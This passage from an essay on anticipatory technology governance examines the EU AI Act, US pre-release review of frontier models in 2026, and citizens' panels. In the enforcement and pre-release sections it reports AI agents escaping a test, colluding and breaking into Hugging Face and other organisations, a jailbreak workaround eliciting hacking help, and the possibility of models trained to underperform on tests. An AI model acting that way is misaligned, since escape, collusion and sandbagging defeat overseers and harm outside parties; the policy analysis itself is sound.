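The philosopher Alfred Nordmann had criticised this kind of mismatch, arguing that ethicists who treat remote possibilities as imminent divert attention from present problems. Urueña (2022) replies that Nordmann's criticisms overlook how much anticipatory practices differ. That is a fair defence of Fisher's work, which dealt with experiments under way, but it is less convincing for the forum. Its organisers could have asked citizens about silver particles in clothing, about which regulators still had decisions to make.

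### No power to stop anything

The programme could not refuse a grant, delay a product or require an agency to respond. It was also small. Guston estimates that the two centres cost roughly $25 million over ten years, and that all the social and ethical research together made up less than 1% of federal spending on nanotechnology. The government requested $1.5 billion for the field for 2009 alone, according to PCAST's *Report to the President and Congress on the Second Assessment* (2008), a review by the president's science advisers.

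Guston's *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) answers three objections. The first is that nanotechnology is too vague a category to govern. The second is that the public knows too little about it to contribute. Michael Cobb (2011), one of the forum's organisers, confirms that awareness stayed low. The third is that social scientists become complicit in the excessive ambitions of a technology's developers by working so closely with them.

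Guston regards anticipatory governance as a capacity of society as a whole. The programme's job, in his view, was to prepare scientists, officials and citizens to make better decisions themselves. He concludes that listening to people excluded from earlier debates may not be a complete solution, but can help turn technology towards more humane ends.

This is a reasonable defence of a research programme, which has no democratic mandate to veto anything, but it is less satisfactory as an account of governance. Better-prepared people still need an institution in which to use what they have learned, and neither Congress nor the agencies provided one. The complaint about complicity is also partly justified, since the centres depended on a funding programme whose main purpose was to develop nanotechnology quickly. Still, Fisher had to be inside the laboratory to influence experiments, which required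 some closeness to the researchers.

### The OECD's version

The term now has a wider meaning. *Anticipatory governance for newcomers*, a comparison of four countries, describes a separate tradition in which governments use foresight to plan for rapid change of any kind. The OECD's 2024 framework resembles both traditions. Its five elements are guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international cooperation. It retains foresight and engagement but has no separate element for social scientists working in laboratories. The closest equivalent is its advice that developers should build in privacy, security and ethics from the start.

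In 2025 Perset and colleagues applied the framework to AI. They ask governments to agree on values and apply them at every stage of a system's development, and to watch for early signs of harm. The OECD's AI incident monitor collects cases from the news, which they acknowledge probably gives an incomplete picture. They also ask governments to use foresight. An OECD expert group that began work in 2023 identified 21 possible benefits of AI, 38 risks and 66 policy responses, including limits on certain "red line" uses.

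For regulation, the paper recommends common standards and "sandboxes", in which a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision, typically for about six months, with some legal requirements waived. Norway opened one for AI that uses personal data in 2020, and Singapore opened one for generative AI in 2023. Companies should examine how others might misuse a system and design safeguards early, when changes are easiest.

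A sandbox lets a regulator see how a product behaves before it is in general use, which the nanotechnology programme could not do. But it works by relaxing rules for companies that volunteer, so it does not restrain companies that stay out. The paper's recommendations are also only advice to governments.

Perset and colleagues say that governments should consult citizens only if the results can still influence a decision and leaders are genuinely willing to consider them. The 2008 forum did not meet this condition, and meeting it may be hard. The European specialists whom Ojanen and colleagues surveyed considered greater citizen participation in AI policy one of the most desirable changes, but thought it less likely to happen than others.

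## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, unlike the American nanotechnology programme. It bans some uses of artificial intelligence, sets conditions for selling systems for certain other uses, and places duties on companies that develop general-purpose models. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, hoping to settle the rules before most of these uses became common. The first draft did not address general-purpose models, and legislators added a chapter on them before the Act became law.

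### How chatbots changed the draft

The Commission's draft sorted AI by use, with no special rules for a spam filter but many for software that chooses among job applicants. This approach depends on each system having an "intended purpose". *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines this as the use that the provider intends, according to its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider is the company that sells the system under its own name.

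A general-purpose model can write a poem, summarise a contract or rank job applicants, so it has no single intended purpose. National governments had noticed this problem before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Their joint position, adopted six days later, covered general-purpose AI but left the Commission to decide later how the rules would apply. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for specific duties on the developers of such models. France, Germany and Italy objected that autumn and proposed codes of conduct instead. Negotiators agreed on binding duties in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

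The process had taken three years and three months, and the rules for models like ChatGPT came well after deployment.

### What the Act bans and what it regulates

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Companies may not, for example, build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images of faces from the internet. They also may not use AI to read employees' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

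High-risk systems are legal but must meet certain requirements before sale. Some are safety components of products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. Others are used for purposes listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring, exam grading, credit scoring or border control. The Commission can add uses to the annex, but only within the broad areas the annex already covers.

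The Act places few or no duties on companies that make or use most other AI software. Since August 2026, however, companies have had to make it clear to people when they are talking to a chatbot, and to label deepfakes. Companies that make general-purpose models have separate duties, whatever people use the models for.

### Selling a hiring system

Suppose a company has developed software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. To sell it in the EU under the high-risk rules, the company must take six steps.

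1. It decides whether the software is high-risk. The annex covers systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. Software that does only minor preparatory work is exempt, but not if it profiles people, as a ranking of candidates does.
2. It identifies foreseeable harms, such as discrimination against women or older applicants, reduces them and tests the result. It must keep doing this for as long as the product is in use.
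3. It checks that the training data are relevant and representative, and looks for bias in them. It may use sensitive data such as ethnic origin for this, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards.
4. It designs the software to be accurate and secure, to keep automatic records, and to let a person at the employer's end override or stop it.
5. It writes technical documentation for the authorities and instructions for employers, and sets up procedures for managing quality.
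6. It carries out a conformity assessment, which is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. It then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark found on many European products, and registers the system in an EU database.

The company does the conformity assessment itself. Among the uses in the annex, only biometric systems such as face recognition can require an outside assessor, according to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act. National authorities can later demand the documents, order the product off the market and fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover.

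The EU regulates many toys and machines in the same way. A toy maker can measure whether a part is small enough to choke a child, but there is no agreed test of whether a ranking of job candidates is fair. Until a technical standard exists, the company selling the ranking system has some freedom to choose a test its product will pass.

Employers must also tell applicants that the system is in use and assign a trained person to supervise it. Some employers, mainly public bodies, must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Commission was still consulting on a template for that assessment.

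### Releasing a frontier model

Developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build products on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" have stricter duties. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations.

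A developer can count these operations and usually estimate them before training starts, so the threshold is almost as clear as Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research, provided the regulator can trust the developer's figures. But it is only a rough guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computation. The Commission can change the threshold or add a smaller model to the list, and a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size.

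A developer whose model reaches the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model from theft, report serious incidents and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that sets out detailed procedures for meeting these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

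Signing the code is voluntary, and the European Parliament and Council of the EU note that such codes have "limited legal effect". In practice, however, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, expects companies either to have signed it or to comply with the code's three chapters in another way, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

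A developer that follows the code gives the AI Office a report on a frontier model's risks and safeguards, but it can release the model without prior authorisation unless the Commission intervenes. EU law on genetically modified crops, by contrast, required BASF to wait for approval of its potato. The AI developer must produce evidence about safety, as supporters of the precautionary principle recommend, but scientific doubt alone does not keep the model off the market.

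Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Intervening after release lets useful models reach people quickly, but the regulator may learn of a serious fault only when millions of people are using the model.

### The Digital Omnibus

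On 19 November 2025, less than nine months before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed delaying them. The final law justifies the delay mainly on the grounds that the technical standards that would help companies comply and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were both late. Keeping the original date would therefore have raised companies' costs too much. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the standards are meant to turn the legal requirements into concrete processes, which the seller of a hiring system lacks.

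Public authorities were responsible for some of these problems. Governments had until 2 August 2025 to name a contact point for supervising the market. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission they had done so, according to Gao Ya (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The Commission had wanted the starting dates to depend on when the standards were ready, up to a final deadline. Parliament preferred fixed dates, to give companies certainty, and adopted that position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*). Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)). Arba Kokalari, who helped lead the work in Parliament, told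 entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" (iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*). The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline (Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*).

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
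| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses in the annex, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products with their own safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Some products will be exempt even after the new requirements take effect. If a company lawfully sells even one copy of its hiring software before 2 December 2027, it can generally keep selling that version without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. This protects established products, which Collingridge expected to be the hardest to control. Because software changes often, many products may not keep the exemption for long.

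The Omnibus also tightened some rules. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of people without their consent. Such "nudification" apps were already widespread, and the original Act had not banned them. The Omnibus extended the AI Office's authority over products that companies build on their own general-purpose models.

### Enforcement in late 2026

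For a year after the duties on general-purpose models took effect, the Commission had no power to enforce them. In July 2026, shortly before it gained that power, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

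The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they prevented theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about the break-ins, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. In November it was asking both companies how many incidents there had been and what they had changed since.

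Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that by 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

Any case would have to overcome the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers whom Constantin cites say that this exemption covers the incidents. It does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but it is unclear whether that includes a closed test from which a model escapes. The Commission could also argue that the escapes revealed a failure to assess risks properly. If it loses that argument, the Act will provide little protection against even serious harm that a model causes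 before its release.

The AI Office also has few people for this work. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Across the whole office, 40 of 140 staff worked on safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In an open letter that Uuk describes, several research and campaign groups pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers report about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check their claims about computing power and test results.

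The Act has most clearly affected companies' paperwork and labelling. Developers have written risk procedures to comply with the code, and more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, have signed a separate code on marking AI-generated content. There is less evidence that the Act has changed which frontier models companies release, or when.

### What European experts expected

A policy Delphi study published by Ojanen and colleagues in December 2025 records what specialists expected shortly before the Act became law. A Delphi study questions experts in several rounds, usually to bring them closer to agreement, but a policy Delphi looks for the range of opinions and the reasons for them. In April 2024 the researchers invited 203 people, of whom 22 answered the first questionnaire and 19 answered the second, which asked more about specific policies. Twelve answered both, for a total of 29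 participants.

In the first round, 18 of the 22 respondents thought AI would probably develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. Only about a third thought the Act's risk-based approach was likely to last as general-purpose systems became more capable. More than four in five were neutral or doubtful about whether governments would severely restrict larger models for safety reasons in the next few years. They were less worried about the economy, and only about one in five thought the EU's rules were likely to drive innovation abroad.

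In the second round, two-thirds of respondents rated having enough money and staff for enforcement "very important" to keeping the Act up to date. It ranked ahead of five other factors, including a definition of AI that does not depend on particular techniques. Regulatory sandboxes, which the OECD recommends, ranked last. Four in five respondents opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation, including codes of practice.

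The panel was small, and only two people from industry answered the first questionnaire and only one answered the second, so the results on self-regulation and innovation probably overrepresent the views of people who support regulation. The emphasis on enforcement is more convincing, since companies also want to know how authorities will apply the law. Delays with the national authorities and the small size of the evaluation unit have since given the experts good reason for concern.

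### Too early or too late?

Some critics say legislators fixed the Act's categories before they understood the technology. A Delphi participant called the Act "too complex, definitions too broad and ambiguous", and another said that many people still saw it as rushed. The case for this view is strong. The draft's categories relied on a product's intended purpose, just before products without one became the most widely used kind of AI, and the requirements for high-risk systems became law before anyone had written the standards for meeting them. AI agents are even harder to categorize, because an employer can ask the same agent to book a trip or to shortlist candidates. Other participants thought the broad definitions would help the Act adapt.

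The opposite complaint is that the Act came too late and that legislators then weakened it. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring tool that marked down applications from women. The EU's rules for such tools will take effect more than nine years after that report. One of the Delphi experts warned that if governments wait until a technology is in wide use, the market may settle into an unsafe state that is even harder to change.

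The criticism that the Act came too late applies better to its hiring rules. Legislators knew about the harm in 2021 and chose a sensible category, so the long wait since then is an example of the pacing problem. General-purpose models better support the criticism that the EU legislated too hastily, since few legislators foresaw their importance. Slow negotiations helped in this case, because an Act finished in eighteen months would have placed no duties on frontier models, and the EU would have had to start again after ChatGPT.

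## Government review of frontier AI models in the United States

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act, but in June 2026 its government forced one company to withdraw two frontier models and persuaded another to delay the general release of a third. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Its rules are secret, and outsiders do not know which models it covers or whether companies may share those models with foreign governments.

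### From reporting to early access

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold in the AI Act, and to hand over their safety test results. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry. Officials could learn about the largest models but could not stop one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which the law firm Linklaters describes as a sign that he wanted lighter regulation.

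In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a new institute in the Commerce Department test their models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the testing continued. Either company could still release a model regardless of the results.

Pressure for stronger measures grew in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's chief economic advisers, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. (The Food and Drug Administration licenses medicines.) In May Trump withdrew a draft order hours before he was due to sign it, over concerns that it would slow American companies in their race with China. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other outsiders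 received it, while some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a voluntary procedure:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
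2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on meets that definition.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The main purpose is to give defenders a head start, so that banks, hospitals and utilities can repair their software before attackers have the same model. Officials get no power to reject a model, and by its own terms the order provides no authority for mandatory licensing. Another article in Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have required licences without a new or existing statute to authorise them. Ten days later, the Commerce Department relied on an existing statute.

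### June and July 2026

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations for defensive work. The company says that before the launch, its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to get around Fable's safeguards.

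On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using either model, wherever they were. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It called the order a recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

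The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify flaws in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes this as a workaround, found by Amazon and five other companies, that opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes that. When the company tried the same task on weaker models, including some from competitors, many found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic's account is more detailed, but the company had the most to lose, and Amazon would not discuss what it had told officials.

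Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what the government had required Anthropic to do. On 30 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, lifted the controls on both models. DW reported that, according to his letter, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

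As OpenAI prepared to launch GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to begin with a small group of approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees in a memo that officials were approving access "customer by customer". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

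The government acted on GPT-5.6 at a much better time than on Fable 5. Few people were using GPT-5.6, so a change would have disrupted little, whereas the order against Fable 5 interrupted customers' work around the world. But OpenAI could legally have refused. The company described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case, according to a second report in Fortune (2026). It also wrote in a blog post, quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

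Conner doubts that the choice was free. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, he argues that the order against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. OpenAI agreed to the limits within two weeks of that order, which supports his view. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, lent it further support when he later said that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

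### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department's letter was the type that confidentially tells one company it now needs a licence to export a particular item. Such letters are binding and can take effect immediately. Congress wrote the underlying law to control what American companies send abroad, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the law poorly suited to an AI model that people use over the internet.

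One problem with the letter is that it applied to almost every foreigner in the world, although the regulation it cited concerns military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China. Another is the meaning of "export". Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, but only if the company "releases" the technology to that person. A Fable 5 user types a question and reads an answer but never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The department has long treated ordinary cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

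The government could reply that competitors can copy a model using only its answers. In a practice called distillation, a competitor asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version customers run, but the rules do not treat giving a foreigner that version inside the United States as an export.

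The administration had also weakened its own case in May 2025, when it rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have created an export category for model weights. A legal technology company sued over the letter on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later.

Anthropic obeyed the letter at once despite these doubts, so in practice the letter was as binding as any licensing law. In *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the AI policy publication *Transformer* objected that officials had acted without formal tests or an agreed threshold for danger, and called the result the worst version of a licensing regime. The criticism of the procedure is fair even if the concern about Fable 5 was genuine, because Anthropic could not have known before the launch what standard it had to meet.

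### A secret framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework on 3 August but did not disclose the text, the tests or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It went through the document with selected companies the next day and had no plans to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that may see it.

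People briefed on the meetings described parts of the framework to reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It covers closed models, which their developers keep on their own computers, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security. It does not clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the developer must keep the model in a secure environment, limit employees' access and log who uses it. Officials from several agencies share responsibility for the review.

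Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt. This is hard to justify if the aim is to catch mistakes while they can still be corrected, because no developer can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Anthropic, by contrast, could switch off Fable 5 in an evening. The best open models have usually been less capable than the best closed ones, which makes the exemption less dangerous for now.

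There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer could train a model to do badly on a published test of hacking ability, and attackers could learn from the tasks. The definitions, deadlines and names of the responsible officials are less sensitive. In September the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for documents about the framework. The administration later declined to hand over the key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

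Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines officials giving one political party early access to a model before an election and refusing the other. People already had reason to wonder about the administration's motives in June, because it was in court with Anthropic over whether the Pentagon could label the company a supply-chain risk. Conner still thinks a president may need to restrict a dangerous model for a time, under a law that requires disclosure and lets the company go to court. Anthropic also wants a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process.

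### The comparison with drug approval

Thalidomide led Congress to strengthen federal drug law in 1962. Until then, a company had to show only that a new drug was safe, and it could start selling if the FDA raised no objection within a fixed period, initially 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who kept thalidomide off the American market, had to keep asking for more data to stop that period from running out. Since 1962 a company has had to wait for FDA approval and supply "substantial evidence", from well-controlled trials, that the drug works.

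The trials make this burden of proof manageable. Before treating anyone, the company specifies who will take part, what the comparison group will receive, and which result will count, such as the number of heart attacks over five years. Both sides then know the criteria for success, and the company can't change them after seeing the results, though a reviewer can still misjudge the evidence.

The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market fell from more than 40 a year before the 1962 drug law to about 16 a year afterwards, and he blamed the law for most of the decline. Critics replied that the number had started to fall before 1962 and also fell in other countries. Evidence in the law's favor came from the FDA, which reviewed about 3,400 products it had cleared under the old rules and judged more than 1,000 of them ineffective.

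Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) studied a later reform, which sped up reviews by charging drug companies fees. They estimated that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner and lost at most 56,000 from drugs that the FDA later withdrew as unsafe. These estimates depend on many assumptions, but they give legislators some evidence about whether a review takes too long.

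No American law requires developers of frontier models to prove anything before release. In June, Anthropic nevertheless bore the burden of proof, because it had to satisfy officials without knowing what standard they were applying.

Reviews also have no agreed endpoint. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks, the techniques that get around a model's safeguards. Their draft scores a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would probably score low for what it adds, so an agreed scale might have prevented much of the dispute between the two sides.

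The government's classified test is a start. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, which favours mandatory review, argues that the test could become the basis for a binding system. But it measures only a model's ability to attack computers, not other ways the model might do harm. And unlike a drug trial, which also observes what happens to patients, it shows only what the model can do. The harm from hacking depends on who uses the model and how well others have protected their systems.

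A drug has a stated use and stays the same after approval, but an AI model can change after release, and customers connect such models to new tools all the time. Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards within three weeks of its launch. A regulator could approve each significant change, as the FDA does for medicines, but would have far more changes to review. It would also have to measure the effects of delay. The 19 days without Fable 5 disrupted many people's work and may have prevented some attacks, but there is no good estimate of either effect.

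### Models at work before release

Keeping thalidomide off the market did not protect all Americans from it. The company that wanted to sell it had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors, supposedly for testing, and some of their patients had babies with the deformities the drug causes. Congress and the FDA therefore tightened control over experiments as well as sales. A company must now submit its plans to the FDA before it gives a new drug to anyone, and the agency can stop the trial.

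AI developers have no such obligation. A company can use a new model for its own software and research for months before offering it to customers. During that time, a thief could steal the model, or the model could damage systems inside or outside the company. It could also help build a more capable successor before any official has seen it.

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 came from an internal test of the hacking skills of OpenAI's agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in an August investigation that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another when they should have been isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. No customer was involved, so a review before public release would not have prevented the break-in.

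The framework does little about companies' use of their own models before release. According to Axios, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. That timing makes sense for a review of what customers will receive, because an early version may lack the final safeguards, but it also means that the government sees the model after the company has already used it.

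Members of both parties responded to the break-in with a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm" (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objects that such proposals leave unclear who would decide, what exactly would shut down and when that would be justified. The department's power would also be of little use until someone outside the company knew about the emergency.

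### Amodei's plan and its critics

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. The government could block dangerous training. A company whose new model was much stronger than its last would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

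The waiting period begins when the company has the model, so it covers internal use before release, which a pre-release review does not. It would give testers time to find faults before the model influenced its successor. Deciding when one model is "much stronger" than another would be hard. If the law used a fixed threshold, a company could advance in steps just small enough to avoid the wait. Someone would also have to check that engineers were not using the model during the wait, which only people inside the company could easily do.

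Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which usually means that an industry has come to control its own regulator. Large companies can afford lawyers and safety teams that a small competitor cannot, and a law written around Anthropic's existing practices would cost Anthropic the least. This is a good reason for legislators and independent experts to set the details.

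The charge is less convincing against the waiting period, which would hurt the leading companies most and give their competitors time to catch up. It applies at least as well to the administration's own framework, under which a group of large companies knows the rules and their smaller competitors do not.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Two companies have opened themselves to outside review without waiting for a law to require it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff nearly the same access as an employee. It compared them to the examiners American regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI may remove confidential information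 and ask for a delay.

These evaluators can see how a company uses a model before release, which federal reviewers mostly cannot. They may also notice pressure to cut corners that would never show up in a test result. Some limits on publication are reasonable, since a report could reveal trade secrets or an unfixed security flaw. But readers cannot tell how important a redacted passage was, and if a report is delayed by a few months, the company might have replaced the model by the time it is published.

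METR's staff have less power than the bank examiners they have been compared to. An examiner works for the government, has a legal right to see a bank's records and can start proceedings that force it to change. METR's staff are at Anthropic by agreement with the company and cannot order it to stop using a model. If they found a serious danger and Anthropic disagreed, they could publish a warning, but the government would have to find a legal power to act on it.

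## Citizens' panels and local votes on AI

The American review of frontier models in 2026 involved companies, officials and a few outside evaluators, but no ordinary citizens. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards. Governments and companies have also asked smaller groups of people to study AI and then give advice. In November 2026, voters in dozens of American towns decided whether to allow some of the data centres that AI depends on.

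### Belgium and Taiwan

Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, during its six-month presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate European laws. Sixty people chosen by lot met over three weekends and wrote a report on how the EU should handle AI. The first weekend was in late February, according to DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies. By then, ChatGPT had been publicly available for almost fifteen months.

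The panel was also poorly timed to influence the AI Act. Negotiators had agreed on the Act's main terms in December 2023, and the European Parliament adopted it in March 2024, before the panel had finished. The citizens could still hope to affect how the EU applied the Act, but nobody had a duty to answer them.

Taiwan's assembly of March 2024 had a narrower subject: fake advertisements, often with AI-generated images of celebrities, that scammers were using to lure people into false investments. The country's digital ministry, then led by Audrey Tang, sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose a group of about 450 volunteers that roughly matched the population. They met online for a day in groups of about ten. Tang had introduced this kind of online forum, called an Alignment Assembly, the year before with the Collective Intelligence Project, a policy organisation, according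 to TIME's *Audrey Tang*.

The participants wanted platforms to verify who was paying for an advertisement. One group proposed that a platform that ignored a warning about a scam should compensate the victims. In July 2024 Taiwan's parliament passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to check advertisers' identities and can make them share liability for losses if they leave scams online. The assembly came after deployment, since fake advertisements were already common, but parliament passed the law only four months after the deliberation.

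The assembly probably did not cause the law alone. Online fraud was already a major political issue, and the government wanted to act. But platforms and some citizens might have attacked new advertising rules as censorship, and the assembly gave ministers evidence that a cross-section of the public supported the rules. Like the Danish panel of 1987, it seems to have strengthened a policy that already had political support. Taiwan's government had no legal duty to respond to its assembly either, but the ministry that organised it was also working on the legislation and had a practical reason to use the results.

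The European Commission has since held a larger panel on a much broader subject. About 150 citizens from all 27 member states spent three months on the health of democracy, with AI as one of many topics, including social media, inequality and crisis preparedness. *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience* reports that they finished on 22 November 2026 and handed 23 recommendations to one of the Commission's vice-presidents. The recommendations are not binding, and it is too early to know what the Commission will do with them. A panel that covers so much will probably say less about any one bill than Taiwan's did.

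### Panels run by AI companies

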